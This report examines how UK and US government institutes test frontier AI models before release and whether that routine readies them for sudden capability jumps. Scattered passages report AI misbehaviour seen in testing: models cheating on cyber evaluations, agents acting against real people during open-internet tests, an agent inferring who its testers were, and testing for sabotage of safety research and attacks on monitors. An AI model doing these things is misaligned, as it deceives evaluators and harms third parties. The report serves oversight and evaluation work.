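# Routine pre-deployment testing and government readiness for a sudden jump in AI capability

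## Who tests AI models for governments, and what would it mean to be ready?

Several governments now employ technical staff to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. The best-known testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both date from November 2023. They see unreleased models only because AI companies agree to show them, and neither decides whether a model goes on sale. Most of their work is routine. They test a model when a company has nearly finished developing it, then report what they found. It is less clear whether this routine also prepares a government for an emergency in which a new model turns out to be far more capable than earlier ones.

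An AI model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached so far. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations resemble exams. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the American center, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of them correctly. Other evaluations are practical exercises. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack over many steps.

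In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Developers often hand over a version with weakened safeguards or none, according to the May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses CAISI. They do this because testers learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

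### The bodies and their mandates

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces the UK's AISI to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023 and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

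*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper for the institute, gave it a single mission, to "minimise surprise" for Britain and the rest of the world when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper gave two reasons for the state to do the testing. Companies ran most evaluations of the strongest models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

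The same paper limited AISI's role. AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It also has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If AISI concluded that an unreleased model was dangerous, it could tell the company and ministers, but it could not stop the release.

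Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's founding paper had given more prominence to issues such as bias and the health of democracy. Only the emphasis changed, since the institute still lists research on how AI systems could influence people's views. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

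The American body has had three names in three years. President Joe Biden established it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News story. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the Trump administration announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". By late October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order uses the existing legal definition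 of artificial intelligence for the new term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so the term covers the same technology. This report calls the center CAISI from now on because it had that name during most of the relevant events.

CAISI's mandate is wider than AISI's in some ways and narrower in others. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Besides testing the newest American models, this small office assesses rival countries' systems, looks for hidden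 backdoors in them, and represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

The center's place in government is also not fully settled. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently become an informal second boss, with center officials asked to report to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the story feared political pressure on the center's findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money, of which it has little.

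Other countries have built similar bodies, which have had a common forum since 2024. Representatives of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose mission statement (2024) describes it as a group of technical organisations. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued a document on best practice, which is typical of the network's work. The network spreads testing methods so that a score means the same thing in Nairobi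 as in London, but sharing methods does not give any member the right to see another country's unreleased models.

### Readiness as an emergency task

Suppose a developer tells a government that its newest model is much stronger than the last one, perhaps strong enough to break into well-defended networks without human help. Ministers have to decide that week whether to warn hospitals and banks, ask the company to wait, or do nothing. They need to know what the model can do and how sure the testers are.

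Evaluation readiness is a government's ability to find out quickly and reliably what a new model can do and how dangerous it is. The deadline of a few days is a working assumption, but speed and reliability conflict whatever the deadline. Testers in a hurry may miss some of what a model can do and give ministers false reassurance, which could well be worse than telling them "we don't know yet". The UK government was aware of this danger in 2023, when it listed an "evaluation-capability gap", meaning that evaluators underestimate the system they are testing, among AISI's possible research topics.

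Evaluation readiness concerns what a government can learn before an AI system fails, which is different from being ready to respond once one has caused harm. US policy explicitly addresses response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan on the need for "prudent planning" so that the government can limit the damage if AI systems fail. A country could be good at either kind of readiness without the other.

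Getting an answer within days requires practised staff, working tools and access to the model. Practised staff have recently run the same kind of test on similar models, and can tell whether a model failed because it cannot do the task or because a piece of software crashed. The tools include the test questions, the simulated networks and the software that runs them. They also include earlier models' scores, because a new score means little without a comparison. Access means having the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off, and enough computing time to test the limits of what it can do. A determined government can probably hire the staff and build the tools given a year and a budget, but the developer decides whether to grant access.

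Britain's experience shows how long it can take to start testing without a standing team. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the science department had only one AI researcher, as he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and it published its first technical results that May, by which time it had a team of over 30. If an alarming model had appeared in June 2023, the government would have spent much of the next eight months recruiting. A standing team can start testing the same week if the developer gives it access.

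The comparison somewhat overstates the standing team's advantage. Hogarth's group was inventing a new kind of institution, while a team formed today could immediately download Inspect, the testing software that AISI made freely available in 2024. An emergency might also loosen hiring rules and budgets. But the software would not come with people who had used it on the previous generation of models, or with a working relationship with the companies, both of which routine testing is supposed to maintain.

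### Five conditions

The argument that routine testing prepares governments for a sudden jump in AI capability depends on five conditions. If one fails, ministers may get a late answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

1. Tests recur often enough to keep skills fresh. AISI's posts for 2026 include evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within weeks of that, the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July (jointly with CAISI) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. A team on that schedule meets each change in how models behave soon after it happens. A team that saw one model a year would have to relearn its trade each time.
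2. The tools can still measure a much stronger model. If the last model already solved nearly every task in a test, the next one will score about the same whether it is slightly better or vastly better.
3. Access holds at the moment of need. A company may share ten models in a row and withhold the eleventh. The worrying possibility is that the reasons to withhold, whether commercial or political, grow with the power of the model.
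4. The tests reach the models where the jump occurs. Developers often use a new model inside the company before they release it. If the jump happens there, a test timed to the public launch comes late, however well the testers carry it out.
5. Findings reach someone who can act. Since the testers cannot block a release, their work has an effect only through a company that chooses to listen or an official with powers of some kind.

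Routine testing helps most with the first of these, almost by definition. It also helps the tools keep up, because testers notice when a test has become too easy, though they may not have a harder one ready. It helps much less with access. Frequent contact may build trust with a developer, but a developer that shares by habit is not obliged to keep sharing in a crisis.

In Britain, the route from testers to decision-makers is short. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, would also become security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. At the end of November AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the institute published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security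 Institute*). The route looks quite different in the United States, where CAISI convenes TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from across government through which other agencies comment on its evaluations. The center has no permanent head, and ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began to ask about this in August. NIST has since published draft guidance from the center on measuring the help that AI gives to a would-be attacker or any other user, and practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but neither contains findings about a particular model. Officials who can use the center's unpublished findings may still receive them privately, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that the fifth condition fails in the United States, though it makes the condition hard for outsiders to check.

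The nearest official statement of this argument is in AISI's founding paper, where the UK government wrote that AISI should ensure that the country is not "caught off guard" by progress at the frontier, and that evaluations could "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". Hogarth argued in 2024 that government can keep pace with the technology only if it works in quick, repeated cycles. In the US, NIST described CAISI's agreements with developers as flexible enough to allow a rapid response to further advances. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's whole operating model is built around seeing models early, and that this access has been under threat.

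Those claims are about the value of early warning, speed and access. The conclusion that regular practice leaves a government able to judge a sudden jump in capability within days is an inference from them. The five conditions are a reconstruction of what would have to be true for that inference to hold.

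## How does a pre-release test run, and what does it leave behind?

Much of the work in a pre-release test happens before the testers have the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a routine it calls preregistration. Staff choose the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report, including the kinds of headline they expect to write. Colleagues review and approve all this before anyone connects the model. They do this early because a developer may grant access close to launch, and nobody wants to spend those days arguing about method. This is also the part of a test that a government can do without any developer's help.

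### From the developer's notice to the report

In 2024 AISI gave priority to models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It used the computing power used in training as a rough guide and admitted that this could miss some risky systems. AISI gave each exercise a code name, separate from the company's, and only staff on a named list could know the details. A leak about an unreleased product could do a developer considerable harm, and the developer would presumably not invite AISI to test its next model.

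Under a US executive order of June 2026, officials ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a model before it goes to "trusted partners", the companies selected to receive it first, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The request covers only models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in early August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

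The testers also have to decide which dangers to look for. AISI's 2024 list covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; the ability to act for long stretches without human oversight; and the strength of a model's safeguards.

Two joint tests from late 2024 illustrate the remaining steps, because the testers published their methods at length. AISI and CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each body ran its own tests, and they compared findings. They tested Sonnet's capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They left safeguards out of the o1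 tests, perhaps because the version they received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release.

Testers can have deep or shallow access to a model. AISI wanted both the version that the public would get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off separate safety filters and train the model further on particular tasks. Developers did not always offer that much. After AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, a critic inferred in a piece titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the access had been "maximally shallow", since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the critic reasonably worried that testers with shallow access might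 miss a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, would find later.

Connecting the model means putting it inside a program that lets it act. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described a simple loop in their technical report on Sonnet. The program sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with its next action. The program turns the reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual machine and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model finishes or runs out of turns.

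A fault anywhere in this loop looks like a weakness in the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the early version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Their staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the program to recover from errors, and they warned that a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests. If they had relied on the first results, they would have told both governments that o1 was weaker than it was.

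Such repairs are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. With Sonnet, staff ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for signs that something had held the model back. They changed the prompts and environments before running the full set. The practice tasks have to differ from the scored ones. Otherwise, testers would tune the program around the model to the scored tasks and overstate what the model can do. With o1, problems remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. AISI still said it could not assess the ceiling of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. It had tried only one design for the program around the model.

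Because a model may answer differently each time, testers repeat each task. CAISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. About 35% of attempts succeeded, but o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once. The 45% figure matters more if an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the tries are independent.

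People also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Specialists from the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, went through o1's transcripts with CAISI's own experts and judged how realistic the challenges were. In the Sonnet test, AISI's staff found attempts in which the model had located the hidden string but submitted it in the wrong format, and counted them as successes. When Sonnet failed a task alone, they also experimented with describing the flaw in the target system to see whether the model could then exploit it. The results of these hints may be more useful for early warning than the pass rate, because they indicate how far the model was from succeeding.

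Both institutes gave each developer their findings before launch. The public got the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after. AISI withheld its biology findings from the public both times. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirmed that the government tests had taken place but left out the results. Both institutes reported that they could usually get past the Sonnet safeguards they tried. Each report included a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether the model was safe to release.

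Some US agencies learned about the results through staff who helped with the tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, in addition to the NSA and CISA staff who helped with the cyber tests. Some of the agencies that would have to respond to an alarming result would therefore already know how the testers had reached it.

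### How long a test takes

The two institutes did not give the length of either 2024 test in days. They wrote only of a "limited period of access" and said that longer tests with more resources would have supported firmer conclusions. AISI's plan from the same autumn is more specific. It divided testing into three tiers, each of which could trigger the next:

- Light tests are automated and cover many subjects. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
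- Standard tests add manual elicitation and some work by outside experts. They take another one to two weeks, and AISI would start them if the light tests pointed to a relevant increase in ability.
- Elevated tests can include studies of how much a model helps real people with a task. They take several weeks, and AISI reserved them for significant capability jumps or worrying results from the standard tests.

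AISI called these tiers an ideal and a work in progress, but they suggest that a jump in capability would be hard to judge within days. AISI thought the slowest tests were necessary for such a jump. The only tier that fits into a week is the one AISI rated low on accuracy and on confidence that it had seen the model's best performance. Running all three tiers in sequence would take about a month at the quickest, roughly the whole of the 30 days that US officials may now request.

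Practice can shorten the preparation and checking, but it can do little to shorten the weeks that people need to try out a model in a laboratory study. Running the light tests first also carries a risk, because if they miss an ability, nothing prompts the deeper tests. AISI listed this as an open scientific question. A standing team can probably give ministers a provisional answer in the first week and a better one a few weeks later, which is still valuable as long as the ministers understand which one they have.

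### Why a score needs a baseline

Testers need results from earlier models to tell whether a new model's score is a sudden jump. Suppose a new model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks. If the previous three models, released four months apart, solved 15%, 25% and 35%, the new one is on trend and there is no need to alert a minister. If they solved 15%, 18% and 20%, the new model's gain of 25 points is alarming, because the earlier gains were only two or three points.

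AISI builds baselines by periodically testing models that are already public. It reported in May 2024 that it had run such tests the previous month, covering cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. It also gives some tests to people. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A model that answers half the questions correctly has therefore beaten the experts in both subjects, which readers could not tell from its score alone.

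In the 2024 tests, the institutes compared each new model with several older ones. In the o1 test, the older models included the upgraded Sonnet, which the institutes had tested earlier.

| Test (scores in %) | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| AISI: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
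| CAISI: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

Neither model looks like a jump in capability, and several of the gaps may be noise. For example, o1 led the best older model by ten points on the public hacking challenges. The standard errors, which measure how much a score might shift with a different sample of tasks, were 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for the older model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the lead.

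Both models attempted the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. That is better evidence of a real but narrow improvement than the ten-point gap. CAISI could see it only because it had each model's result on each task, so headline scores alone make a poor baseline.

A model's baseline score can also change from one test to the next. In November, Sonnet solved 36% of AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks. In December, AISI reported 46% for the same model on 13 tasks. With so few tasks, each one accounts for seven or eight points, and the December test used the released version of Sonnet rather than the early one. Changes to the software around the model may also have contributed. For o1, the technical report's summary gave 46%, while the detailed results and NIST's public account gave 36%. A ten-point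 rise between two models on such a small set could easily come from the test rather than the models, so testers who change their tasks or tools need to run the old models again.

### What had changed by 2026

In 2024 the testers limited how many steps a model could take and spent far less on each task than a human specialist would have cost. They warned that this might understate what the models could do. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising such limits changes a model's measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to advance. If testers give a new model a large computing budget and compare it with an old baseline from a model that had a small one, they may see a jump that comes partly from the difference in budget. AISI has since released a tool that repeats each test until the result is precise enough, so that more computing time goes to the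 tests with uncertain results.

Checking transcripts now matters as much for successes as for failures. In July 2026 AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to measure, so an unchecked score may be too high as well as too low. The institute has published software that helps people search long transcripts and decide which parts to read closely.

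AISI also tests for more things than it used to. It now tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and its staff attack the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their own AI. Its hacking tests now include cyber ranges as well as short puzzles, and Claude Mythos Preview made its most notable gains on the ranges in April 2026.

Secrecy has become harder because testers may now have to keep secrets from the model as well as from outsiders. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Code names are a sensible precaution against gossip, but they offer little protection against a model that can work out such details.

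Some tests also became more dangerous to run. By mid-2026 AISI was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters off, to match what a real attacker would have. In July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, redesigned tests and added real-time monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Monitoring the model during a test is now a separate step, and an emergency test will need people or software to do it.

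### What is left for the next emergency

AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its then director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*. In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations for the US body CAISI. The two totals aren't comparable, because AISI counted models while CAISI counted evaluations, and one model can go through several, such as a cyber test before release and another afterwards. AISI's total also includes tests done after release, since its research covers models released as far back as 2022, before the institute existed. The totals are better evidence that testing is regular, as AISI averaged slightly more than one model a month over its first two years.

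The report on a particular model is the most visible product of testing, and the first to lose its value. The institutes published their Sonnet findings on 19 November 2024, 16 days before o1's release. Officials facing a new model in 2026 gain little from knowing which safeguards failed on Sonnet two years earlier. Findings about weaknesses that testers help companies fix also lose some of their value. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had exposed dozens of such weaknesses. The repairs made those companies' products safer. The next model may have different weaknesses, but testers can draw on their experience of finding the earlier ones.

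The scores stay useful longer than the conclusions because they become part of the baseline. From two years of scores, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months or so. Suppose the best model today can manage one-hour tasks. At that pace, the best model eight months from now should manage two-hour tasks. If it manages eight-hour tasks instead, it is 16 months ahead of the trend. A minister can understand that comparison without knowing anything about hacking challenges, but officials could not produce it during the emergency week if nobody had tested the earlier models consistently.

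The code is also reusable. AISI said after its first year that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build, and staff can run them on one model after another. Besides Inspect, AISI released part of its engineering toolkit to the public in June 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. Outsiders still don't have AISI's unpublished tasks or their detailed results.

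Contacts and channels cleared for sensitive information are harder to copy. AISI asked developers for regular technical discussions, before and during each test, with the employees who knew the model best. When time is short, it helps to know which engineer can explain why a model keeps garbling its commands and who can authorize switching off a filter. Security arrangements also take time to set up. AISI worked with government specialists to secure its systems and wrote its own rules for handling companies' secrets, while CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified facilities. These arrangements can outlast the staff who made them, but a working relationship with an engineer usually depends on one staff member and may be lost when that person leaves.

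## Does regular testing keep skilled staff in government?

Regular testing gives staff practice, but it doesn't by itself keep them in government. CAISI kept testing frontier models through the first half of 2026, yet it lost two directors between April and July, and ABC News reported departures without giving a number. AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff. It has several times as much money as CAISI and special permission to hire outside the normal civil service rules. Since both institutes test, money and hiring rules probably explain more of the difference than testing does.

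### Money and headcount

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to the July annual report of DSIT, the science department that houses it (DSIT, 2026). Not all of them test models before release; some study, for example, how to keep AI systems under human control or how society could adapt to them.

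CAISI received up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million, according to the Washington think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress). Published comparisons with AISI differ because some include the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News left out the loan and put it at about eight times. The budget without the loan is now the relevant one, because the period the loan covered ended on 30 September.

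Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, but gave no headcount for either. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. If CAISI spent nothing on computing, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30.

The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in 2027 and to fund 34 new posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 54%, but about two-thirds of that cut comes from not repeating one-off projects that Congress had added. Closing a programme that helps small manufacturers would remove another $175 million and 89 staff posts. Neither cut includes CAISI's testers, but they could still suffer indirectly, because CAISI tests models on biology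 and funding for NIST's biotechnology measurement would fall by a third.

Congress may not follow the request. The year before, it rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. A larger CAISI has support in both branches. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. But the House bill that would put CAISI into law authorises only $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped members from proposing more. IFP, which argues for a bigger center, estimates that a basic version would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million.

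### Pay, hiring and leadership

AISI uses an allowance to pay researchers more than civil service pay scales permit. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Cyber Security Researcher*, offered £85,000 to £135,000 depending on level, and roughly half of that was a "technical talent allowance" on top of a normal civil service salary. DSIT offered up to £174,000 for the director general who would oversee all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). A senior researcher at AISI can therefore earn more than three-quarters as much as one of the department's top officials.

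CAISI can pay individuals at least as well as AISI can. IFP based its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, while AISI's £135,000 is about $180,000 at $1.33 to the pound. Special hiring authorities allow higher salaries for senior researchers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the federal maximum at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what industry pays even for average AI talent. CAISI's disadvantage relative to AISI is therefore that it can afford fewer people, and both institutes pay less than the companies do.

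Hiring speed matters too, because good candidates don't wait. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes AISI's solution. British civil servants must normally win their jobs in open competition, and the commission enforces that rule. In 2024, AISI told the commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them, so the two bodies piloted "Class Approvals". These let AISI appoint a limited number of people to agreed types of role without open competition, if they pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI regularly reports to the commission on how it uses them. The commission was satisfied enough to raise the limit and offer the scheme to other organisations, though it didn't say how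 long AISI's hiring now takes.

Some of the jobs filled under the exceptions are temporary, which is a drawback for readiness. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment, approved for 24 months from around April 2025. Unless the department extends the appointment or makes it permanent, AISI will need a new head of testing in spring 2027. If someone had joined on the same terms for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test in autumn 2024, their appointment would already have ended.

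CAISI has had the less stable leadership this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, to run the center as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November. Frontier AI companies are an obvious place to recruit experienced testers, but their researchers would now have to wonder whether officials might hold their employer against them.

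AISI's leadership has changed as well. Its director, Ollie Ilott, left in August 2025 to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, then served as interim director. By the end of November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors. The Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances. These changes look less damaging than CAISI's because Ilott moved to the department that houses AISI and Leung stayed on as vice-chair, so their former colleagues can still ask them for advice.

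### How practice might keep a team ready

Regular testing should help, because staff who have just dealt with one model's faults, such as o1's garbled commands, should recognise the next model's faults sooner. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, and a manual can only list faults that earlier models had. If a model stops halfway through a simulated attack, for example, an experienced tester may suspect a limit in the software, because an earlier model stopped at the same point for that reason.

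Someone who worked at AISI throughout its first two years could have been there for most of the 30 or so models it tested, while even a well-qualified replacement from a university might never have seen a model tested from the inside. This is a strong argument for testing often, but it is also why turnover is so harmful. Headcount doesn't measure how much experience an institute has kept, since a team can grow while its most experienced members leave.

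Early access to models might also persuade researchers to accept lower pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and AISI lists early access among its main resources. That fits the idea, but neither source claims that access is why people join. When Leung explained to the Civil Service Commission why AISI had recruited successfully, she credited the hiring process they had worked out together. People may also join because they want to serve the public or are worried about AI.

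Access to unreleased models probably helps AISI recruit from some employers more than from others. A university researcher who moves to AISI gets to study models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen. A researcher at OpenAI already sees OpenAI's models earlier than any government does, but AISI can offer that person the chance to compare several companies' models. This might be worth a pay cut to someone who cares about the whole field, though someone who joined for that reason would also have a reason to leave if access lapsed.

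CAISI's experience is the best available evidence on these arguments, and it is mixed. The center has kept testing since the Biden administration, and Transformer reported in July that it still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. So interesting work may well have helped keep some specialists through a difficult year, but it wasn't enough to give CAISI stable leadership or prevent departures.

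### When several models arrive together

A bigger difficulty is that companies don't time their releases to suit government testers. An institute with just enough staff for a normal month will have too few when several models arrive at once. A sudden jump in capability could easily come in such a month, because rivals often release models soon after each other.

Suppose an institute has 12 staff who can run pre-release tests, and a full test takes six of them four weeks. The four weeks are the upper end of AISI's 2024 plan for light and standard tests together. The other two numbers are guesses. If the institute tests slightly more than one model a month, about half the team is free at any time to repair software and write new tests. Two models at once occupy everyone. Three at once would need 18 people, six more than the team has. The team could take six weeks instead, but it would finish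 almost two weeks past the 30 days of access that US officials can now request. Or it could put four people on each model and do two-thirds of the planned work in four weeks.

The first warning would be delayed much less than the full results. If a light test takes six people one week, the team can finish two in the first week and the third by the middle of the second. If only one model looks alarming, the whole team can then run the full tests on it and might finish about three weeks after the models arrived, provided that 12 people can usefully share the work. This is a good plan as long as the light tests catch the jump and only one model has made that jump. If all three look alarming, the full tests still take six weeks.

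IFP describes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as part of one significant jump in hacking ability. AISI evaluated the two models within weeks of each other, so it can evidently handle two in quick succession. But in the example, once there are two models to test, nobody is left to help with a third.

The simplest remedy would be to employ six more testers than a normal month requires. At IFP's cost per employee, this would cost $2.1 million a year, or about a fifth of CAISI's $10 million. Six people at AISI's top advertised salary, with the same allowance for overheads, would cost about 2% of its budget. Between emergencies, the extra testers could build new tests or do research. But a busy institute might come to depend on them for its normal work and no longer have a reserve.

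### Where extra testers could come from

AISI already has a reserve of sorts in its researchers, who could pause their own projects for a month. Many of them presumably know the models and the software well. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They also note that less pre-release testing would free up capacity. But testers would then get less of the practice that is supposed to keep them ready.

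Help from allied institutes has the longest record. AISI and CAISI have tested several models together since 2024, and they have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model tests. This is good evidence that they can work together, but weaker evidence that one can reduce the other's workload, since each still ran its own tests in 2024. A rush of new models would also reach both institutes in the same week. They could divide the models between them, but then each government would have to rely on the other's judgement about a possible threat to its own security.

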